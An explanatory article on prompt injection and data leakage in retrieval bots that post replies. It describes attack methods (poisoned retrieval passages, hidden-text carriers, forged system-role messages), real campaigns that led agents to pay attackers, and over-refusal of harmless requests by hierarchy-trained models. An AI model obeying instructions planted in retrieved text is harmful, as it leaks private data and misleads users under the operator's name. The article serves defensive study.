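# Prompt injection and data access risks in bots that retrieve documents and post replies

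## What a retrieval bot with posting rights is, and what can go wrong

A retrieval bot is a chatbot that answers questions by searching a collection of documents, then posts the answers itself in a chat channel, forum or comment thread. It writes the answers using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The bot searches because the model's training data contains little from a company's internal documents and nothing from after the model was trained. Retrieving relevant passages and giving them to the model along with the question is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

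The model receives the operator's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages as one run of text, and it may act on an instruction anywhere in that text. Anyone who can write to one of the searched documents can therefore try to steer the bot, an attack called prompt injection. The damage may affect only the person who asked if the bot answers privately, but if it posts its answer, everyone in the thread can see a wrong answer or a private document.

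### From document to posted reply

Suppose a company that makes office printers runs a help bot in its chat workspace. The bot searches three sources: the public manuals, the internal wiki where support staff keep their notes, and a forum where any customer with an account can post. It replies in threads that outside customers can read. A customer asks in one of these threads why a printer loses its network connection after an update.

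Before the question came, a program had collected the documents, split them into passages and built an index. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) did this with a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. They split the copy into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar vectors. The help bot's knowledge base, its indexed collection of documents, is far smaller, but a company can build it the same way.

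When the question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector too, and the search ranks the passages by how well the vectors match. In Lewis and colleagues' notation, with $x$ for the question, $z$ for a passage, and $q$ and $d$ for the two encoders, the weight of a passage is

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^{\top} q(x)\right)$$

and the search keeps only the top few (five or ten, during their training). Nothing in this formula stands for who wrote the passage or who may read it. A forum post that closely matches the question outranks a manual page that matches it less well, and so does a confidential wiki note. A company that wants the search to take account of authorship or permissions has to build that in separately.

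Next the program assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. Lewis and colleagues joined the retrieved text to the question. The help bot's context also includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (answer politely, stick to printers). It includes the conversation so far as well, since a follow-up question often makes no sense without it. The model then writes a reply, and it does more than copy the retrieved text. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

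Finally, the program posts the reply. Lewis and colleagues' system did not post its answers; they scored them against test sets. Posting requires write permission, the right to change something that others see or use, and this permission lets the bot reply in the thread under the company's name.

RAG is attractive partly because the operator can update what the bot knows by changing the documents, without retraining the model. An attacker can exploit the same property. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works on attacks, defences and testing. The central problem it describes is that an attacker can succeed just by changing what the search finds, without touching the model or the prompt that the user sees.

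### Who may do what

Five groups of people have a stake in a single reply, and the company trusts them with very different things.

| Party | In the example | What the company trusts them with |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The team that runs the bot | The system prompt, the choice of sources, the bot's accounts |
| Asker | A support employee or a customer | Asking questions; employees may also read the wiki |
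| Readers of the reply | Everyone in the thread, including outside customers | Public information only |
| Manual and wiki authors | Employees | Text that the company publishes or works from |
| Forum authors | Anyone with an account | Posting in the forum under their own names |

The company never meant forum authors to have any say over the bot. Model developers make much the same distinction. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude names three "principals" whose wishes the model should weigh (Anthropic, the operators who build on its service, and the end users), and forum authors whose posts the bot retrieves are not among them.

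The context can carry some of this information in the form of message roles, which are labels that show where each piece of text came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, has five: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for those from whoever built the application, user for those from its users, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for whatever a program returned. (What is usually called the operator's system prompt would be a developer message here.) The application sets the role, and the model cannot change it. When instructions conflict, system outranks developer and developer outranks user. Tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it.

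Under these rules, a forum post that the search returns in a tool message counts only as information. But the user role is also, in OpenAI's words, "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", and unquoted text in a user message counts as a possible instruction. If the operator's program pastes forum passages into the user message without marking them off, a stranger's sentence has the same authority as the asker's. Even correct labels work only as well as the model has been trained to follow them, and OpenAI notes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the spec.

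### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program builds a database command by joining its own text to something a visitor typed, and the visitor types part of a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Databases treat instructions and data differently, but a language model only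 predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far and doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the bot's own user. A customer posts a message in the thread that makes the help bot drop its instructions and, for example, recite its system prompt, much as strangers did to a recruitment firm's Twitter bot in 2022. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the bot will retrieve. A support employee asks an innocent question about network settings, the search returns a doctored forum post, and the model follows the instruction in it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot and test applications of their own built on GPT-4. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to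 running a stranger's code. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. Direct injection requires query access, meaning the ability to put questions to the model, while indirect injection requires control of a resource that the model will read. The victims also tend to differ, since in many indirect attacks the person harmed is the one who asked the question. The printer company has made both attacks easy, because a customer with a forum account can question the bot in the thread and write to one of its sources.

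Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although people often confuse the terms, as Willison (2024) complained. It targets the model's safety training, for instance to get instructions for making a weapon, and works equally well on a model with no application around it. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison's test that an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. NIST draws the boundary less sharply. It defines a jailbreak as a direct attack by the user, but also lists jailbreaking among the techniques that an indirect injection can use. The practical difference is large for the help bot. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still post a wiki page into a customer thread, because summarising a wiki page is not a dangerous request.

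### The confused deputy

In the indirect case, the forum author cannot read the wiki or post under the company's name, but the bot can do both. Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy". The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler permission to write any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

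Hardy could not trace the problem to any single line of code. The compiler had authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, but no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. Banning users from naming files in that directory would have blocked legitimate requests, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever a new one was added. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users would have to supply a token for the file where they wanted the output, and they would not have one for the billing records.

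The help bot is a deputy of the same kind. It reads the wiki on the operator's authority and answers at the asker's request, and its reply is shaped partly by text from a forum author. Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but David C considers a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so designers should work on limiting the damage its confusion can do. The post repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have its privileges reduced to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule defeats the purpose of the help bot, which is to draw on both the wiki and the forum. Once a forum passage is in the context, the bot may do only what a forum member may do, and that excludes reading the wiki.

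### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. When a bot has all three, an attacker can easily use it for data exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone not entitled to it.

The help bot has all three properties: it reads a private wiki, it reads untrusted forum posts, and it posts replies that people outside the company can see. Willison's examples of channels for sending data out are mostly technical, such as a request to a web server, an image that loads from the attacker's site, or a link for the user to click. An attacker targeting the help bot needs none of these, because they can join the thread as a customer and read the bot's replies. Willison's list of real cases includes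 Slack's assistant and a GitHub connector. In the GitHub case, the data also went out through posted text.

Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed nearly all the cases on that list, usually by closing the outward channel. The printer company can strip images and links from replies, but it cannot stop the replies without switching off the bot. Dropping the forum from the index would not remove all the untrusted content, because questions from outside customers are also untrusted. NIST observes that when a bot is meant only to summarise database rows or document text, users can often extract the full content simply by asking.

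Meta has turned the three conditions into a design rule for agents, meaning language models that act through tools. Its "Agents Rule of Two" says that, until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to "change state or communicate externally". The last property is broader than Willison's version, and posting a reply both changes state and communicates externally. A help bot with no access to the wiki or any other private source would satisfy the rule and could not leak wiki pages, but it could still post whatever a forum author got it to write. Meta presents the rule as protection against the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, so less serious ones remain possible.

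### Three kinds of harm

Willison's conditions describe the harm of disclosing private data, which for a retrieval bot is a matter of degree. Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy allows. For example, a wiki note might record that an update breaks the network card in one model and name the hospital where this first happened. The customer in the thread should learn about the network card but not the hospital. Even without an attacker, a support employee who asks an honest question in the wrong thread can expose the whole note.

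A bot that reads untrusted content and posts replies can produce false or hostile text even without access to private data. NIST lists demonstrated attacks in which injected text made a system misreport its sources or hide some of them, and warns that attackers could use the same methods to send people to fake login pages. In the printer company's thread, the obvious danger is a reply that recommends a driver from the attacker's website. Greshake and colleagues worried that users rely too much on the confident tone of search chatbots. The help bot's replies have that tone and also carry the company's name, and customers who never asked anything will read them too.

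Misuse of tools depends on what else the operator has connected. A tool is a program that the model can call. The model writes a request, the application runs it, and the result goes back into the context for the next step. If the help bot can open repair tickets or order replacement parts, an attacker can try to trigger those actions too with an injected instruction. Injected instructions can also waste the bot's time or tell the model that it may not use the search, and NIST counts both as attacks on availability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that wider tool access and more outside data sources extend the attack surface well beyond any single user prompt. David C suggests estimating the stakes by asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the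 same tools. For the printer company, the attacker would be a stranger from the forum with the bot's login, able to order parts and post in every customer thread.

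## How outsiders' text gets into the bot's sources and search results

The forum is the most obvious way for strangers to get text into the printer company's index, but most companies have several others.

| Source | Who can write to it | How the text reaches the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews and page comments | Customers, sometimes anyone | The bot's operator indexes the whole page, comments included |
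| Support tickets and emails | Anyone who contacts the company | The bot searches old tickets for past solutions |
| Forum posts | Anyone with an account | A program copies the forum on a schedule |
| Public chat channels | Anyone who joins | The bot searches the channel's history |
| Web pages | Whoever runs the site | The bot searches the web, or the operator indexes chosen sites |

A source that only employees can edit may also contain outsiders' text. When a support employee pastes part of a customer's ticket into an internal wiki note, the index doesn't show that the customer wrote it.

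Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured who plants instructions for language models on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for about 4,000 typical phrasings, added pages from two other search services, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions after a largely manual review. Most of these (12,075) came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Site operators had written 81% of the Common Crawl cases, often to keep AI crawlers away from their content. Contributors to hosted listings, such as job adverts, had written 18%, and users writing comments or posts only 2%. The 2% figure understates the risk from comments, because one operator can put the same line on thousands of pages. User-written injections appeared on 81 of the 285 affected sites.

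### From forum post to search result

Suppose a customer writes in the forum that their printer lost its network connection after an update and that restarting the router fixed it. That night the company's crawler, a program that fetches pages and saves copies, visits the forum. A second program removes the formatting code and splits the text into chunks. Chunk length is a compromise because a long chunk mixes several subjects and a short one may cut a thought in half, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Operators commonly try several lengths on a small set of test questions and keep the one that works best, according to *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The second program then indexes each chunk by its vector, by statistics about its words, or by both.

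Splitting text into chunks can separate a passage from information that would help a person judge it. On the forum page, the customer's name and the date appear above the post, and a moderator may have replied that the advice is wrong. The chunk may contain none of this, and the model will receive it only if the operator's program stored it with the chunk and later adds it to the context.

The index also holds its own copy of the text, so if a moderator deletes a post, the bot can keep retrieving the passage until the program next compares its index with the forum. Planted text can also stay on the original web page for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Of the copies they could retrieve, 93% of those from three months earlier already contained an injection, as did 77% from six months earlier and 66% from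 a year earlier. These figures cover only pages that still had injections in October, so they don't show how many injections had disappeared from other pages by then. When the researchers loaded live pages in January 2026 to check which injections a visitor could see, about a third of those in the pages' visible structure were gone.

As long as a planted passage stays in the index, the bot can retrieve it for any user whose question matches it, in any thread. Checking users' questions doesn't help, because they contain nothing suspicious.

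### Ranking by similarity

Many search systems compare a question with a passage by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. With $q$ for the question's vector and $d$ for the passage's,

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

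In a simplified example, each text has a vector of three numbers that measure how much it concerns networks, updates and paper. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none has such a clear meaning. The customer's question about losing the network after an update gets the vector (4, 3, 0). All the vectors in this example have length 5, so the denominator is always 25.

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Score |
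|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post on losing the network after an update | (3, 4, 0) | (12 + 12) / 25 | 0.96 |
| Manual page on connecting to a network | (5, 0, 0) | 20 / 25 | 0.80 |
| Wiki note on paper jams since an update | (0, 3, 4) | 9 / 25 | 0.36 |

If the search keeps two passages, the model gets the forum post and the manual page, in that order. The forum post ranks first because it covers both halves of the question, as posts by people who have had the same problem often do. The post would have scored about as high if a stranger had written a false remedy in it.

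The scores only rank passages, so a similarity search always returns something, however poor the match, whereas a keyword search can return nothing. Willison (2024), in *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, describes a demonstration bot that a developer had built on the documentation for Willison's own software. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it answered in the character of a witty gerbil. The documentation didn't cover the subject, and the closest match was a passage in some release notes, where an example command told a model to play a gerbil and a sample reply talked about snacks. The bot's model followed that instruction, which was meant for a different conversation, even though nobody had attacked the bot.

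An operator can set a minimum score, below which the search returns nothing. That would probably have stopped the gerbil, but it does little against a passage that someone wrote to match the question.

### Getting a planted passage into the top results

Planted text can't affect an answer until the search returns it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call this the retrieval condition. For an attack to succeed, the text must also lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Their attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, and can add a few texts to the knowledge base but can't read it or query the model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker also knows nothing about the search system. *PoisonedRAG* suggests that an attacker could add texts through Wikipedia edits, websites that a crawler would visit, or company insiders.

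Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, for 100 questions in each of three collections. The success rates below are for the harder version, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model.

| Collection | Genuine texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

Five planted texts among millions could fill the search results because the search returned only five passages per question. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages it returned were planted, so the model usually saw little else. The planted texts contained false statements but no instructions, so this attack is closely related to prompt injection but not the same. It matters just as much for a bot that posts answers, because a false remedy does the same harm whichever attack produced it.

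Injected instructions are harder to get retrieved, because an instruction such as "send this file" has little to do with a question about printers. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, using 11 standard collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They planted one text for each of 100 questions per collection and checked whether it reached the top five search results. Plain injected instructions never did. Much of the earlier research had skipped this test, either by placing the malicious text directly in the context or by having the user ask for the email that contained it.

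Chang and colleagues adapted the text to a particular question, after which it ranked in the top five results almost every time in most collections, and usually in more than 80% of cases in the two hardest. They needed no access to the documents, and the adaptation cost as little as $0.21 per question. They then planted single emails in a real company's archive and had agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer ordinary questions about the archive. A system of several cooperating agents ran the attacker's code in up to 80% of trials, compared with no more than 4% for a single agent using the same model. Both setups almost always retrieved the planted email, so retrieval alone did not determine whether the attack succeeded.

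The size of the collection made no visible difference to retrieval, but the strength of the competing documents did. Chang and colleagues measured that strength by the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document. In MS MARCO, this score averaged 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. In a medical collection where the attack never failed, the average was about 0.64. For the printer company, this means that a question with several good manual pages is harder to attack than one the manuals barely cover, but the poorly covered questions are the ones customers are likely to take to the forum.

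The attack also depended on knowing or guessing which encoder the target used. Text adapted to a small open encoder reached the top five only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's encoder, although text adapted to OpenAI's worked on most of the others. Chang and colleagues tried three defences at the search stage: rewording the question, filtering out text that looks statistically unnatural, and masking random words. Rewording reduced the attack's retrieval rate by less than 10% in most collections, and adapting the text to several wordings restored it. The filter also failed once they adapted the text to it, and masking had almost no effect.

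They did not test reranking, in which a second model reads the question together with each shortlisted passage and reorders the list. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many older attacks, including PoisonedRAG, are much less effective when the system splits documents into chunks and reranks the results. When the chunks were small, the best-matching chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document was only about a third as similar to the question as the whole document was. Hu and colleagues note that earlier tests often used documents too short to need splitting, and that even slightly rewording the question could halve an attack's success.

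These findings show that the 2024 attack could do less to a working product than estimated. Splitting and reranking still aren't a defence, because both groups then built attacks that withstand them. Nie and colleagues' attack kept about 80% of its similarity when text was split into the same small chunks. Hu and colleagues' attack was up to 1.68 times as effective at changing factual answers as earlier attacks designed to do so.

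### Text that human readers never see

Web pages contain text that browsers don't display, such as comments in the code, image descriptions for blind users, and metadata for search engines. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in such places, and more than half of all cases were in the headers that a server sends with a page. A program that indexes only the page's text would drop those headers, so many of the injections on the web would never reach a typical knowledge base.

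Other hidden text, such as white letters on a white background, survives and looks like the rest of the text once the program has removed the formatting. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages containing real injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text (8% for small models) and in 1.1% with a snapshot that preserved the structure of the displayed page. The usual way of preparing pages for an index therefore discards evidence that would help the model recognise the injected text as out of place.

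Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much an operator gains by cleaning pages before indexing them. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, has 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, with injected instructions in five kinds of carrier, among them hidden passages, image descriptions and zero-width characters (which take up no space on the screen). The prompt told the model not to follow instructions in retrieved text. Attacks succeeded at these rates:

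| Carrier | No defence | Hidden text removed | Characters normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off-screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

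Normalising means converting look-alike characters to a standard form and deleting invisible ones. In the last column, every sentence of the answer must also cite a retrieved passage, and the model rewrites any sentence that does not. Each cleaning step works on the carriers it was designed for and hardly affects the others. Neither step helped with accessibility labels, so most of the improvement there must come from the citation rule.

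The full set of defences cut the attack success rate from 22.7% to 4.3% on 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forums. It cut the rate from 28.9% to 5.4% when the attack texts were revised to get around defences. Removing hidden text added only 3.1% to the response time, and combining it with normalisation slightly worsened the ranking of genuine results. The models were older open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the injections themselves, so the undefended rate of 25% is a poor guide to how a current model would handle an average web page. The comparison between defences is more useful. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49% used visible instructions in the body of the page, which no cleaning step will remove.

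### What criminals have done so far

Google searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that most injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where Google says people have also seen injections. Khodayari and colleagues also found few attempts to extract data, only 13 in 15,387 cases, but most of those targeted customer-support bots, which are more likely than a crawler to have access to something worth stealing.

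According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools, but neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Reuse alone is weak evidence of organisation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and many of those were site owners' attempts to protect their own content.

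Clearer evidence of crime came in July, when *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described two campaigns that the security company Zscaler had found on the live web. In one, a fake documentation page for a programming library contained instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, paid to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained instructions for agents to treat it as the genuine site. Both groups had first raised their pages' search engine rankings, which made agents more likely to retrieve them.

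Mascellino names no victim whose agent paid. The available success rates come from Zscaler's own test, in which it used 26 different models to run an agent on the sites. Four models made the payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did when Zscaler also supplied the real site for comparison.

Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents in this way. A Russia-aligned group also put injected text in its malware to disrupt AI-assisted analysis of the code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). None of these reports describes criminals attacking a help bot through its knowledge base, but they do show that people are trying the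 method for money, on pages that such a bot could index.

### Defences before the model reads anything

The most reliable measure is to leave a source out. If the printer company indexes only its manuals, people who post on its forum can't reach the model through the search. But the company loses customers' own fixes, which may be the only answer to a new problem. As a compromise, it can index only the forum threads that an employee has read and approved, or have an employee rewrite the useful ones as manual entries. Similarly, the operator can keep a website's articles and drop the comments beneath them if its program can tell the two apart.

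For the sources that remain, Guo and Wei's results make a good case for removing hidden text and normalising characters, since both are cheap. Forum software usually gives its users little control over a page's code, however, so an attacker there is likely to write in plain sight, where cleaning doesn't help. Searching for suspicious phrases is also less useful than it sounds. Only about half of Khodayari and colleagues' initial matches turned out to be injections, and Google found that most of its early matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection. (Trained detectors that inspect the retrieved passages are a separate defence.)

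Operators can also make sure the bot has good material to draw on besides what strangers write. Chang and colleagues' measurements suggest that filling gaps in the manuals makes the related questions harder to attack. Zscaler's DeBank test suggests that it helps to include an official page in the context whenever one exists, even if forum posts rank above it. That test is weak evidence because it covered only one imitation of one website.

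The program that builds the index can record each chunk's original address, author, and date, and whether the author was an employee or an outsider. This record has to follow the text when someone copies it, or an outsider's ticket pasted into the wiki will count as an employee's work. Although the record doesn't stop the model from obeying a planted passage, it lets the company search only the manuals for a sensitive question, show readers of a reply that the advice came from a forum user, and find and delete every passage from the same account after an attack.

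## How retrieved text steers the model

When a planted forum post contains an instruction, not just a false remedy, the model may follow the instruction even though the operator wanted the passage only as a source of facts. This depends partly on how developers trained the model and partly on where the bot's program puts the passage in the context, which the operator controls.

### Role labels are part of the text

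The help bot's program holds the context as a list of messages, each with a role. Before the model processes the list, software joins the messages into one sequence of tokens and adds special marker tokens that show where each message begins and which role it has. These markers affect the output the same way all other tokens do, by making some continuations more likely. Nothing inside the model checks a sentence's role before the sentence can affect the output.

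Developers can train models to favour instructions, or mark passages as data. David C describes both measures as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. They can make an attack less likely to work, but they can't rule it out.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect a model's internal activity. They put identical pieces of web text inside the markers for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its answer. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity which markers surrounded a token. Because the text was the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

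Next they ran the probes on a conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For the passages where the model reasoned before answering, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning. With all the markers removed, the figure was 83%. With the whole conversation inside user markers, it was 85% again, and the probability of user text was only 2%. The style of the text produced the same internal signal as the marker, and outweighed the marker when the two disagreed. In other models, text written like a user's message still registered mainly as user text when it was inside tool markers.

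A forum author fully controls a post's style but can't change the markers. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most. Style appears to be a cause of this success. Rewording one type of injected text to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument lowered its success rate from 61% to 10%.

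### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to give the markers more weight. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models should rank instructions by role, with system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own output, and tool output last. A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned with the higher-ranked ones. If a customer asks the printer bot to answer in Spanish, for example, the bot should comply because the request serves the operator's purpose. A misaligned instruction contradicts a higher instruction or has nothing to do with it, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

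"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained to follow lower-ranking instructions that align with higher-ranking ones and ignore those that don't. For aligned instructions, a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" was split into parts and placed in different roles, and the model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, it learned to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranking text. Every instruction in a web page counted as misaligned. A second model learned to write injections into search results, with a reward for each one that confused the original model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then learned to answer as if the injections weren't there.

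The training improved results on all of Wallace and colleagues' main security tests, by up to 63%. It also improved results by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training examples, including injections through tools other than a browser. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without the training, worked far less well. But the trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

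OpenAI has since added the developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the resulting rule as a procedure. It begins with $R_0$, the set of all possible replies, and works down the ranking. With $S_i$ for the replies that would satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role,

$$R_i = \begin{cases} R_{i-1} \cap S_i & \text{if any reply is in both sets} \\ R_{i-1} & \text{if none is} \end{cases}$$

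Each role's instructions can narrow the set of permitted replies, but the model ignores them if they would leave no permitted reply. Suppose the printer company's developer message restricts the bot to printers and the customer asks for Spanish. The bot may then reply only about printers and only in Spanish. If a tool message contains a forum post with an instruction to discuss only cryptocurrency, no permitted reply can satisfy that instruction, so the model ignores it.

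A post with an instruction to recommend a particular driver is harder to handle, because the instruction conflicts with neither the developer's nor the customer's. Under the ranking alone, the model should comply, since the ranking only settles conflicts and doesn't establish that instructions in a forum post have no authority. Wallace and colleagues' blanket rule for web pages covers this case, as does the provision in OpenAI's Model Spec that tool messages have no authority by default. The company can also create a conflict by telling the bot to recommend only drivers from the company's website.

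Guo and colleagues train models on simple tasks that each have a high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program checks whether the model followed it. An attacking model tries conflicting messages against the current version of the model being trained, and the training rewards answers that still pass the check. Some tasks only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

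The training also makes a wrong label more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model with this training gives more influence to any text inside a privileged tag, whoever wrote it, and the paper therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement. Even ordinary training data has a similar effect, because its replies nearly always follow the system prompt.

Model developers give operators similar advice, but disagree about where untrusted text should go. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that putting it in a developer message gives an attacker the most control, and recommends using user messages instead. Anthropic wants third-party content only in tool results, never in system prompts or plain user text. Its *Mitigate jailbreaks* adds that operators shouldn't put their own instructions in tool results, since Claude may ignore them or flag them as an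 injection.

### How often models keep to the ranking

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on harmless conflicting instructions, such as how to capitalise the field names in a file. They kept the text of each instruction fixed and changed only its position, its role or the words that introduced it. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63%.

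An operator's policy usually comes first, in its own message, and the retrieved passages come later. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every model from Alibaba's Qwen family followed the later lines in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, followed the policy in most cases. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all the models followed the policy less often when it was in the system or developer role than when the same words came first in a labelled user message.

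Based on a search for typical phrases, the models mentioned a conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of the replies where they had picked a side. A customer reading the help bot's answer would rarely learn that the bot had received contradictory instructions. Laddha and colleagues didn't test attacks or the large commercial models, but those models also have trouble with conflicting instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) reports average compliance across 32 model configurations of 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when tool output contradicted the user.

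### Chatbot plugins on 10,000 websites

Training on roles can help only if the bot's program assigns them correctly. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins, ready-made components that add an AI chatbot to a website. The researchers found 10,417 sites with one of these plugins in the Common Crawl web archive for August 2024, and 17,474 in the archive for April 2025. Of 200 randomly chosen sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered questions. Most of the sites belong to small businesses and organisations, but some belong to local governments, universities and international airports.

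Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, had a flaw that let visitors choose the role attached to their messages. The visitor's browser sent the whole conversation back to the chatbot with every question, and the plugin didn't check whether the visitor had altered it. Seven of the eight accepted forged system messages. Kaya and colleagues used the flaw to try to collect system prompts from 300 live chatbots, so that their later experiments would resemble real sites. Asking directly for the prompt worked in 1% of cases, while using a forged system message worked in 56%. They obtained 219 prompts, mostly light adaptations of published templates, and 97% of them told the chatbot to turn away questions outside its subject.

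The indirect route doesn't require tampering with requests. Fifteen of the plugins can fill the chatbot's knowledge base by scraping the website it serves. Their scrapers remove the formatting and keep all the visible text. On the researchers' test pages, every scraper collected text from outsiders along with the owner's.

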